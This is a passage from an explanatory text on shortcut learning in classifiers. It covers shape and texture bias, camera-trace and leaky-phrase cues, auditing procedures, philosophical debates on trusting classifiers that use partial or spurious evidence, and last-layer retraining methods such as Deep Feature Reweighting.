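The network and the outline of each object were the same in every row. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded out the background texture, and shape bias rose in every model it tested. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. A shape bias of 22% therefore partly reflects how much texture the images contained.

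The shape bias score also doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. A rise in the score may only mean that the network has become worse at recognizing texture.

They also object to limiting the network's answers to a few preselected classes. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. With restricted answers, the averages were 20% and 30%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. People also found the images hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 on the shapes but only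 0.29 on the textures.

### Removing shape and texture

Burgert and colleagues tested reliance by removing cues instead of putting them in conflict. They changed 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 classes in four ways. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each.

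| Retained accuracy | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, older training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP Transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older ResNet50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. A network of the same design scored more than twice as high without local shape when trained with a newer recipe, which uses more varied image alterations and a longer schedule. EfficientNet also had modern training but scored only 24%, so a better recipe isn't always enough to prevent heavy reliance on local shape.

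The size of the drop depends partly on how the team counted answers. They accepted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the top class whatever its probability, the older ResNet50's figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, but the order of the cues stayed the same.

### Why suppression is never clean

A network may lose more accuracy from one alteration than from another because it relies more on the altered cue or because the alteration destroyed more information. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape their alterations left in the images, using statistics such as local contrast and the position of edges. Their smoothing filter left 52% of the texture measure and 80% of the shape measure. Cutting the images into 36 pieces and shuffling them left 100% of the texture measure and 18% of the shape measure. The test therefore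 compared accuracy on images that had lost about half their texture with accuracy on images that had lost most of their shape.

Shuffling also adds edges that were not in the photograph, at the borders between the pieces. Some training recipes alter images in ways that resemble the test, such as blanking out square patches. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the results of pretrained networks, so part of the rise from 28% to 62% could come from training on altered images.

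Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to compare the two cues at equal damage. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, which don't come from any of the networks under test. They then calculate how well these measurements separate the classes:

J = spread between the class averages / spread within the classes

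The damage done by an alteration is 1 − J_altered / J_original, so if J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The team blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, and compared the networks' accuracy where the two alterations did similar damage. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. This suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the earlier conclusion.

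Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, so matching the damage may not be the main reason for this reversal. They used warping instead of shuffling, and a blur that weakens edges instead of a filter that preserves them. In their pilot test, which did not match the damage, the five networks already kept an average of 68% of their accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. The blur also reduced one of the two shape measures to 57% of its original value, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to weakened shape. The result still shows that the ranking of the cues can change with the method of suppression.

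### Which claims conflict

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, an ICML presentation of a position paper, Kayyam (2026) defends the original view of texture with a much simpler experiment. Each training image is 28 pixels wide and contains either a striped square or a dotted circle, so shape or texture alone is enough to classify it. The texture covers only the object, which avoids the problem with backgrounds. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch and tested them on images with swapped textures, only texture, or only shape.

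When the textures were swapped, the networks' answers followed the texture. The networks also did better with only the texture than with only the shape. This second result is less convincing because the texture-only images were textured all over, so they contained more of the texture than the training images did.

Much of this is compatible with the results of Burgert and colleagues. A network can follow texture when the cues conflict and still lose accuracy when local shape is removed, just as the right-hand classifier in the table of points loses accuracy when either cue is missing. The two sides also mean different things by "shape". *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper behind the presentation, argues that evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments, not on the object's overall structure. Burgert and colleagues'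 figures fit that description, since the older ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy when they scrambled the overall layout and 28% when they broke up the parts.

There are two real disagreements. One is about whether removing texture or removing shape hurts the performance of convolutional networks more. Burgert and colleagues find that shape matters more, while Jiang and colleagues and Kayyam find the opposite. The question is still unsettled because the answer depends on how the images are altered, and because texture and local shape overlap, as in a patch of fur, which contains the outlines of hairs.

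The other disagreement is about what causes texture bias. Kayyam attributes it to the design of convolutional networks, which combine small local patches and discard exact positions, and argues that more data will not remove it. But training on repainted pictures raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change in design. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that changes to the training images, such as added blur, noise and colour distortion, affected texture bias much more than the choice of architecture did. It also found that shape could be read from the hidden layers of networks that mostly decided by texture, so those networks had the information but made little use of it.

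Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour but leaves the mechanism intact, so the bias can return when the data shift. The experiment with squares and circles gives this only limited support, because a fully connected network, which has no convolutions, also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the bias.

Both titles are broader than the conclusion an auditor can draw. The finding that a network is biased towards texture is useful to an auditor only if it specifies which images were tested, how they were altered and which answers the network was allowed to give.

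### Natural, medical and satellite images

The same network design can rely on different cues when it learns a different task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on five datasets from each of three fields and suppressed one kind of cue at a time. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

retained accuracy = (accuracy without the cue − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

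With two classes, a fall from 90% to 70% leaves 78% of the raw accuracy but only 50% of the accuracy above chance.

| Field | Strongest reliance | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | Local shape | Little loss from reducing texture or removing colour in pretrained networks |
| Medical images | Colour, in most datasets | Texture mattered for tissue slides and blood cells, much less for retinas and skin |
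| Satellite and aerial images | Texture | Removing colour also caused a notable loss |

These differences make sense, because farmland and housing look like repeating patterns from above, and stains give tissue slides much of their diagnostic information. Individual classes can still differ from their field's average. On ImageNet, 88% of the 1,000 classes depended more on local shape than on texture, but reliance on local shape was unusually low for some classes, including zebras, corn and stone walls.

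A removal test doesn't show whether the cue is core or spurious. If a tissue classifier fails on greyscale slides, it may have used the colour of the stained cells or the colour cast of one hospital's slides. To find out which, an auditor has to change the colour cast while keeping the contrast between the stained parts.

### Traces of the camera

People choose shape, texture and colour for these tests because they can see them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly invisible cues, such as traces left by JPEG compression, resizing and the camera. These traces can predict the subject of a photograph. In a large web collection, for instance, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

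The team tested vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. To classify a test photograph, they found the reference photographs with the most similar numbers and used their labels. They then processed the photographs in two ways:

1. The test photograph and the references of its own class get the same processing, such as the same JPEG quality. All other references get different processing.
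2. The test photograph and the references of the other classes get the same processing. The references of its own class get different processing.

The processing favours the right answer in the first arrangement and a wrong one in the second. An encoder that ignored processing would be equally accurate in both, so the gap between the two accuracies measures how much an encoder relies on it. The test contradicts the cue without changing the contents of the photographs.

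For a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the gap was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing. This shows that the encoder's predictions depend on information about how an image was processed. A simple classifier identified which of six JPEG compression levels an image had from the encoder's representation of it, with 37.3% accuracy compared with 17% for guessing. As with the concept probes described earlier, that accuracy alone doesn't show that the predictions depend on the information.

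To find out where the reliance comes from, Stojnić and colleagues changed the training data. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. Each training image got its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. The networks relied more on JPEG traces as p rose. At high values of p, accuracy fell on the original test images. It rose on test images with the same link between class and JPEG setting, so an ordinary test set held out from the same data would have shown an improvement.

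Networks trained with the JPEG link also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, although the team had not linked these to the classes. The networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel-level traces in general. In a similar experiment with captions, the team built three sets of 6.4 million web images with weaker, natural and stronger links between topics and camera settings. Again, stronger links consistently produced more reliance.

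Processing all the training images the same way may not remove the cue. Networks trained on computer-generated pictures, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings, were still about as sensitive to it as networks trained on real photographs. The image generator may have reproduced traces from its own training data.

Adding blur, greyscale and colour changes during training reduced the JPEG gap from 2.7 to 1.4 points and the resizing gap from 4.2 to 1.8, while ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, but those alterations also weaken texture and colour, so this gain may have little to do with cameras. The traces are also useful for some tasks, as networks more sensitive to them were better at detecting AI-generated images.

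### Phrases that reveal a verdict

In text, a cue can be a phrase that would not exist yet when the prediction is made. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied classifiers that predict whether a claim at the UK Employment Tribunal will win, lose or have some other outcome. The summaries of the 33,158 claims come from judgments written after the decision, so a summary may say that the claimant "failed to" prove something, which a lawyer could not have read before the hearing.

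Legal experts marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims as leaky, meaning that the text revealed the outcome. Nearly all the standard classifiers scored substantially higher on leaky claims than on clean ones. The exception was a classifier that used only single words, which scored 0.01 lower on leaky claims, probably because phrases such as "judgment for claimant" reveal the outcome only as a whole.

This gap alone doesn't prove reliance, because the leaky claims may be easier than the clean ones for other reasons. The team therefore also changed the text. Of the classifiers they could inspect directly, the best used 5,000 three-word phrases, and a language model flagged 200 of these as leaks. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each outcome and averages the three results.

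| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Leaky phrases removed from the test claims only | 60.85 |
| Classifier retrained without leaky phrases | 61.62 |
| Classifier trained on leaky phrases only | 56.07 |
| Legal experts with the same summaries | about 51 |

The 200 phrases alone were nearly enough for the full score, the original classifier used them a little, and a retrained classifier hardly needed them. Someone who saw only one of these results might wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned nothing except leaks (from the 56.07) or that leaks did not matter (from the 61.62).

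The list of phrases was imprecise, however. Two legal reviewers checked 30 phrases, and the language model agreed with one reviewer on 67% of them and with the other on 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a type of claim and would be known before the hearing. Wrongly flagging such phrases makes the leaks look more informative than they are. Missing a leak has the opposite effect on the removal tests, because the classifier can still use it.

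Watson and colleagues also don't report what happens when they remove 200 harmless phrases. Removing any phrase takes away some information, and a drop of 1.42 points is small for a test set of 1,128 claims. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from leakage.

### A procedure for testing one cue

1. **Choose the cue and the failure.** Decide whether the cue is likely to be missing or misleading in use, and define it precisely enough to change it. "Background" could mean the type of scenery, its colour or its area.
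2. **Build matched inputs.** Make several versions of the same inputs, so that the versions differ only in the cue. Comparing photographs that happen to have water with others that don't would mix the effect of the water with differences between the birds.
3. **Measure answers and scores.** Record how often the answer follows each cue and how often it follows neither. Keep the output scores as well, and report worst-group accuracy alongside the average.
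4. **Run a control.** Alter the inputs by the same amount without changing the cue, and subtract the loss this causes.

Suppose an auditor cuts waterbirds out of 500 photographs and pastes them onto new backgrounds.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 95% |
| Bird pasted onto a different lake | 92% |
| Bird pasted onto a forest | 71% |

Accuracy falls by 24 points on the forest. The cutting and pasting accounts for 3 of those points, and the change from water to land accounts for the other 21.

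The control for JPEG traces is to save the image again at its original quality. The control for leaky phrases is to delete equally common phrases that reveal nothing, and to do this several times with different random choices. No single control works for comparing two cues, such as shape and texture, because they are altered in different ways. The auditor can instead vary the strength of each alteration and compare the losses at equal damage, as Jiang and colleagues did, then repeat the comparison with a second way of suppressing each cue.

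## Deciding whether partial use is a reason for distrust

In the example above, replacing a lake with a forest caused 21 of the 24 points of lost accuracy, so that classifier relies on the background. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to distrust it. Some think an answer deserves trust only if it is right for the right reasons, while others think a good record is enough. Research on human judgement complicates the question, because ignoring cues can sometimes improve accuracy.

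### Right answers for the right reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, starts from a case that DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. A hospital trains a network to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The positive X-rays come from one public collection and the negative ones from another, and the collections differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders. The network uses that difference and does very well in tests. Vandenburgh argues that the hospital should not rely on the network, even if it works reasonably well in practice, because the doctors cannot know that its answers are right.

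"Know" has a strict meaning here. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock when it shows the right time has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but does not know the time. Vandenburgh also compares some classifiers to a court that blames a bus company for a crash only because the company runs 80% of the city's buses. A court that always did this would usually be right, but the statistic has no connection with the particular crash.

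To make this testable, Vandenburgh uses a condition called safety. An answer is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the classifier would give the same answer. A situation is similar if it could easily have happened, even if many pixels differ, as they do when a patient is a few centimetres to one side. To test a correct answer of "gull" for a bird on water, an auditor can replace the gull with a warbler and keep the water. If the classifier still answers "gull", the original answer was unsafe.

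A classifier can use an irrelevant cue and still be safe. In Vandenburgh's toy example, a classifier has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is irrelevant and also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, and when x is 0, z is 0. So y can change the score but never the answer, which is always correct. An auditor who finds that a spurious cue affects the scores still has to check whether it can change an answer.

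The argument applies most directly to classifiers that use wrong cues. It applies only in some circumstances to those that use too few. Consider the classifier that answers "waterbird" only if it detects the bill. If no landbird has a similar bill, its "waterbird" answers are safe, even if it ignores every other cue. But its "landbird" answers may be unsafe, because a branch could be hiding a gull's bill.

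Vandenburgh's medical example is a network that mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it labels every patient with either disease as a Covid case. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients for each SARS patient, 99% of those diagnoses are right. In a hospital with two Covid patients for each SARS patient, 67% are right, and Vandenburgh would count all the diagnoses there as unsafe, including the correct ones.

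An ordinary accuracy check in the second hospital would also have revealed the problem. The knowledge argument adds something only where accuracy stays high, and there it depends on the premise that people should act on an answer only if they know it is true. The premise is plausible for holding a bus company liable but less so for ordering a second scan, which a doctor may reasonably do when the chance of disease is only 30%.

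### Errors that nobody would expect

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, object to judging classifiers only by how often they are wrong. They define a strange error by two conditions:

- It results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant.
- People who knew the right answer would find the error radically wrong.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gives the example of Roger, who is almost always right about which pictures show cubes but occasionally labels a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that such a mistake would undermine confidence in Roger's other judgements about cubes, although it barely changes his score.

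Strange errors are hard to foresee because a network may treat very different classes as close alternatives, and because people cannot see what triggers the error. Such errors require a long list of possible answers. A network that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions can make many more radical mistakes than one that only reports whether a disease is present.

Both faults can contribute. A spurious cue that people overlook, such as a trace of JPEG compression, meets the first condition. Using too few cues removes a check on errors. For example, a network that uses only texture has no evidence against classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because it ignores the cat's shape.

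How much this matters depends on how much harm the errors do. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system that is right in 990. The system makes 10 errors where the oncologist makes 50, so it does more harm overall only if its errors are on average more than five times as harmful. Its errors might be that harmful if nobody thinks to check for them.

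Rathkopf and Heinrichs also consider a rule that would admit only classifiers whose errors stay within a fixed distance of the truth. But they point out that no finite test can prove that the limit holds for every input, and that the rule would probably exclude some accurate classifiers in favour of less accurate ones with more familiar errors.

### A good record as a reason for trust

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, applies it to algorithms under the name "computational reliabilism". On this view, a user is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one that is right most of the time. The user does not need to know which cues the system uses. Evidence of its reliability comes from three kinds of indicator:

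- technical performance, such as error rates and validation on new data
- scientific practice, including how well the system implements the concepts and theories of its field
- the judgement of scientific and other communities after debate, testing and replication

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls this justification defeasible, meaning that new evidence can cancel it.

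Durán judges a classifier's reliability by more than its accuracy. If accuracy were the only indicator, both faults would be acceptable as long as the classifier stayed accurate where people use it. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original network had found some real regularity in the photographs. Durán still considers the original network unreliable because it has no connection with legal, social or psychological knowledge about crime.

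That verdict seems right, but it makes the choice of cue matter again. If the second kind of indicator can outweigh 95% accuracy, computational reliabilism also requires something like right reasons, located in the knowledge of the field instead of inside the network. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes high accuracy gained from features that have little to do with the target as an error peculiar to machine learning, although the horse Clever Hans succeeded in the same way.

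A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), an earlier version of the chapter, gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for cancer diagnosis and treatment. It succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies to Humphreys's objection about rare but serious errors, partly by proposing to run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic; otherwise, it may have been bad luck. Rerunning is little help with a trained image classifier, which normally gives the same output for the same image every time.

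Another, more useful proposal is that users state the conditions under which a system is reliable and suspend their reliance when those conditions change. If a face recognition system was designed for uncovered faces, they stop relying on it when people wear masks and can resume when the masks come off or a new method can handle them. But users can only state such a condition if they know about the cue the system uses. Durán also mentions a network that told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Its users would have to know about the snow before they could decide to suspend their reliance on it in winter.

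A third case involves a system that used too few cues. NarxCare, which assesses patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. It counted the prescriptions without accounting for whom they were for. Durán proposes that experts scrutinize critical outputs, in this case by checking the patient's medical history.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes how validation can fail to detect a shortcut. The Covid networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, which exposed the shortcut. But if sick patients were positioned differently from healthy ones in every available collection, a network that used positioning would give the same answers on all that data as one that used the lungs, and validation could not tell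 them apart.

A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the network relies on positioning, but in this scenario no such patient turns up. An auditor would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Oh and Jin accept reliabilism for predictions, but they deny that an accurate network and a faithful explanation of it are enough to show how the disease works. A hospital that only wants diagnoses could use the positioning network as long as its positioning practice did not change, but it would not know that the network's accuracy depended on that practice.

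### Cues that people cannot see

People may also distrust a classifier because its cues look like noise to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that such patterns can carry real information. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

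A useful feature is robust if it still goes with the label after the most damaging small change δ to the input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust, because a change too small for people to notice can reverse what it indicates. The team tested whether a network could learn from such features alone:

1. Take a training photograph from CIFAR-10, say of a dog, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
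2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classifies the photograph as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same with the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these photographs and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images from the same class received the same wrong label, so the visible cues consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly.

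*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges this interpretation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered images that exploit real patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the weaknesses of one particular trained network. A strange error may therefore not come from a real pattern.

A pattern can be real in the data and still be spurious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some non-robust features respond to small patterns tied to visible ones, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues cannot distinguish the two kinds, because its training and test photographs come from the same collection. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features if they could recognize them. They would probably use a fine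 detail of fur but not a trace of the camera's software.

The results are therefore a reason not to distrust a cue merely because it is invisible, but they do not make either fault acceptable. They also make an auditor's work harder. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as networks rely on non-robust features.

### When one good cue is enough

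Psychologists have studied a rule called take-the-best, which decides between two options by a single cue. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* describes the rule as follows: go through the cues from the most valid to the least, stop at the first one that distinguishes the options, and choose the option it favours. For example, someone asked whether Milan or Modena is larger, who remembers that only Milan is a state capital, answers "Milan" without considering any other cues.

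The take-the-best rule can be more accurate than a method that uses every cue. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed data on house prices and found that the rule predicted new cases better than linear regression after 20 training examples, but worse after 100. With few examples, regression fits its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample.

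But Parpart and colleagues deny that discarding information is ever the best policy. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

where X contains the cues, y the outcomes, and θ sets the penalty on large weights. At θ = 0 this is ordinary regression. In their version, which assumes that the direction of each cue is known, a very large θ makes the relative weights equal, so the model simply counts the cues in favour of each option. A second model connects regression to take-the-best in a similar way. In simulations of the first model on 20 datasets, a setting between the two extremes always did best. Giving weak cues a small weight was better than ignoring how useful each cue was.

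*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2008) describes one-reason rules as a bet that the environment will fit them. That bet is worse for most image classifiers than for take-the-best, which starts with the most valid cue and moves to the next when that cue does not distinguish the options. The networks that Shah and colleagues studied chose the simplest cue even when others were more accurate, and learned no other cue to fall back on. Take-the-best had also already lost its advantage at 100 examples, and image networks usually train on thousands. The argument for one-reason rules can support a classifier that uses one carefully chosen core cue, but not a shortcut that training happened to produce.

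Ullman and colleagues reported in 2016 that people can also recognize objects from tiny patches of photographs, and that trimming such a patch slightly can make it unrecognizable to most people. The computer models they tested did not show the same sharp drop in recognition, but Funke and colleagues found in 2021 that this difference largely disappeared when they selected the patches based on the network's own performance. A small sufficient set is therefore not a defect in itself, as long as the classifier can use other parts of the object when that set is hidden.

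### What a second cue adds

A second cue can be valuable even when it does not improve average accuracy. Suppose a classifier can use a bird's bill and its feet, and each indicates the right class 90% of the time. The classes are equally common, and the cues' errors are independent within each class. Both cues are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of photographs and both are wrong in 1%. In the other 18% they disagree, and the classifier picks one at random, so its overall accuracy is 81% + 9% = 90%, the same as with one cue.

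| Cues | Share of photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 82% | 98.8% |
| Disagree | 18% | 50% |
| All photographs | 100% | 90% |

A classifier that used only the bill would also be right 90% of the time, but with two cues the user can tell which answers are doubtful. Out of 1,000 photographs, the user could accept the 820 on which the cues agree, with about 10 errors, and send the other 180 to a person. With one cue, there would be about 100 errors and no indication of which answers were wrong.

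The second cue can also reveal that conditions have changed. Suppose one cue becomes random, perhaps because a new camera blurs the bill.

| Condition | Cues agree | Accuracy with both cues | Accuracy with bill only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues work | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Bill becomes random | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Feet become random | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The user can notice the fall in agreement without knowing the correct answers. The cues should agree in about 82 of 100 photographs, give or take 4, so agreement in only 50 would be a clear warning. The bill-only classifier would fall to 50% accuracy while still dividing its answers evenly between the classes, so the user could not detect the drop from its answers alone.

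In the last row, where the feet fail, a classifier that ignores them keeps its 90% accuracy, while one that uses both cues drops to 70%. Adding a cue that is likely to fail can therefore reduce accuracy, even though disagreement between the cues provides a warning. Someone also has to record whether the cues agree, because a single output label doesn't show this.

Correlated cues provide less of this benefit. If the errors of the two cues have a correlation of r, the cues agree in a share 0.82 + 0.18r of photographs, and when they agree they are right with probability

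(0.81 + 0.09r) / (0.82 + 0.18r)

With r = 0.5, the two cues agree in 91% of photographs and are right in 94.0% of those. With r = 1, they always agree and are right 90% of the time, so the second cue adds no information. Average accuracy is 90% in every case.

Cues can also fail together when conditions change. The colour of the water and the reeds along its edge might both indicate "waterbird". If someone photographs a crow in front of a lake, both cues are wrong, and their agreement would make the user more confident in a wrong answer. Two background cues are therefore a poor check on each other, even if their errors were independent in the training data.

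### Where the two sides part

Some of the disagreement comes from treating the two faults as one. The less-is-more argument is about how many cues a classifier needs, while the knowledge argument is mainly about which cue it uses. Both can be right, because one core cue may be enough for a particular task, and a classifier that uses ten background cues may still be untrustworthy.

The sides do disagree about single cases. If a survey only needs the share of waterbirds at a lake, an average accuracy of 90% may be enough, because the surveyor can correct the total for a known error rate. Someone who has to act on one photograph needs to know whether it belongs to the group with 98.8% accuracy or the one with 50%. A reliabilist can accept this and measure reliability within smaller groups of inputs, as worst-group accuracy does, but the sides can still disagree about how small the groups should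 be. Safety is the strictest standard, since it depends only on this input and the situations close to it.

While conditions stay the same, users can judge a classifier mostly by a long record of accuracy in the same place, and knowing which cue it uses adds little. When conditions change, that record is no longer enough. A user who knows that a network relies on snow to recognize wolves can predict that it will have trouble with huskies in winter, which nobody could predict from its past accuracy alone.

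### Questions that settle a case

An auditor can usually decide a particular case by asking why the cue occurs with the class, whether one can occur without the other where the classifier is used, whether anyone would notice if that happened, and how much harm an error would do. The table applies these questions to an invented classifier that counts gulls and crows at a feeding station by their bills alone, and to the Covid network in use at a new hospital.

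| Question | Bird counter that uses the bill | Covid detector that uses the space above the shoulders |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the cue go with the class? | Bill shape is part of what distinguishes the species | The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections |
| Can they separate in use? | Rarely, because the perch keeps the bill in view and only these two species visit | Easily, because positioning varies between hospitals and patients |
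| Would anyone notice? | Yes, a person checks 100 photographs a month | Perhaps not until other tests contradict many of its answers |
| What does an error cost? | A slightly wrong count | A missed infection or an unnecessary isolation |

The bird counter ignores plumage, size and feet, but its partial use of the evidence is acceptable. It would need another cue if a third species with a gull-like bill started to visit, even though the bill would still be a core cue for gulls. It would also need another cue if the camera were moved and often photographed birds from behind.

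The Covid detector's partial use of the evidence is unacceptable, and a higher score on the original test set would not change that. A low error rate at the new hospital would be a better reason to trust it, but only as long as the hospital kept positioning its patients the same way.

Reliability may not be enough when errors could do serious harm. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that some high-stakes uses need moral as well as epistemic justification, and that this requires robust human processes around the machine's outputs. For the Covid detector, that could mean a doctor who examines the lungs independently and has the authority to overrule the network, since merely approving its answers would not supply the missing cue.

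## Retraining so that neglected cues count

A classifier can neglect a core cue either because the network never learned to extract it from the input or because the network extracts it but gives it little weight in the decision. A developer has to find out which before correcting the classifier, because a network that never learned the cue needs new training, while one that did may only need different weights in its last layer.

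### Missing or merely underweighted

In most image classifiers, the final layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the features. To test whether the features contain the core cue, a developer can freeze all the other layers and fit a new final layer on examples where the spurious cue does not predict the class, such as equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each background. If the new layer accurately classifies birds it was not trained on, on both backgrounds, the features contain the core cue. If it fails, the network either has not learned the cue or encodes it in a form that cannot be extracted with a weighted sum.

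Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran this test on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The spurious cue was a digit, 0 or 1, in the top half, and the core cue was a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the networks scored 0% on images where the two halves conflicted. A new final layer classified those images accurately from the same features when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, so the networks had learned that half even though they ignored it in their answers. When the bottom half showed a photograph of a car or a truck, as in Shah's images, the new layer was accurate only if at least 1% of the training images had been mismatched.

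The features may also come from earlier training. Developers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) cites a finding that such a network reaches about 88% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when only a new final layer is trained. A good result on Waterbirds therefore doesn't guarantee one on X-rays, which look little like ImageNet photographs.

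Removing the background is a quicker check. When Kirichenko's team trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on images with plain grey backgrounds. But a network trained only on birds against grey, which could not have learned a background shortcut from Waterbirds, scored 75.2% on the ordinary images. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower accuracy about as much as a learned shortcut can.

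### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the test into a correction method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the network in the usual way on all the training data.
2. Take held-out examples labelled with both the class and the spurious cue. Keep all of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group.
3. Discard the final layer, freeze the rest, and compute the features of these examples.
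4. Fit a new final layer to the features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Suppose a network has only two features, each equal to +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The bird feature is right in 90% of photographs, and the background feature is right in 95% of the training photographs. If their errors are independent within each class, the best weight for each feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the bird and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background. In the balanced set, where the background is right half the time, its weight is ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.

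| Photograph, with the bird feature right | Original score | Score after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 | 2.20 |
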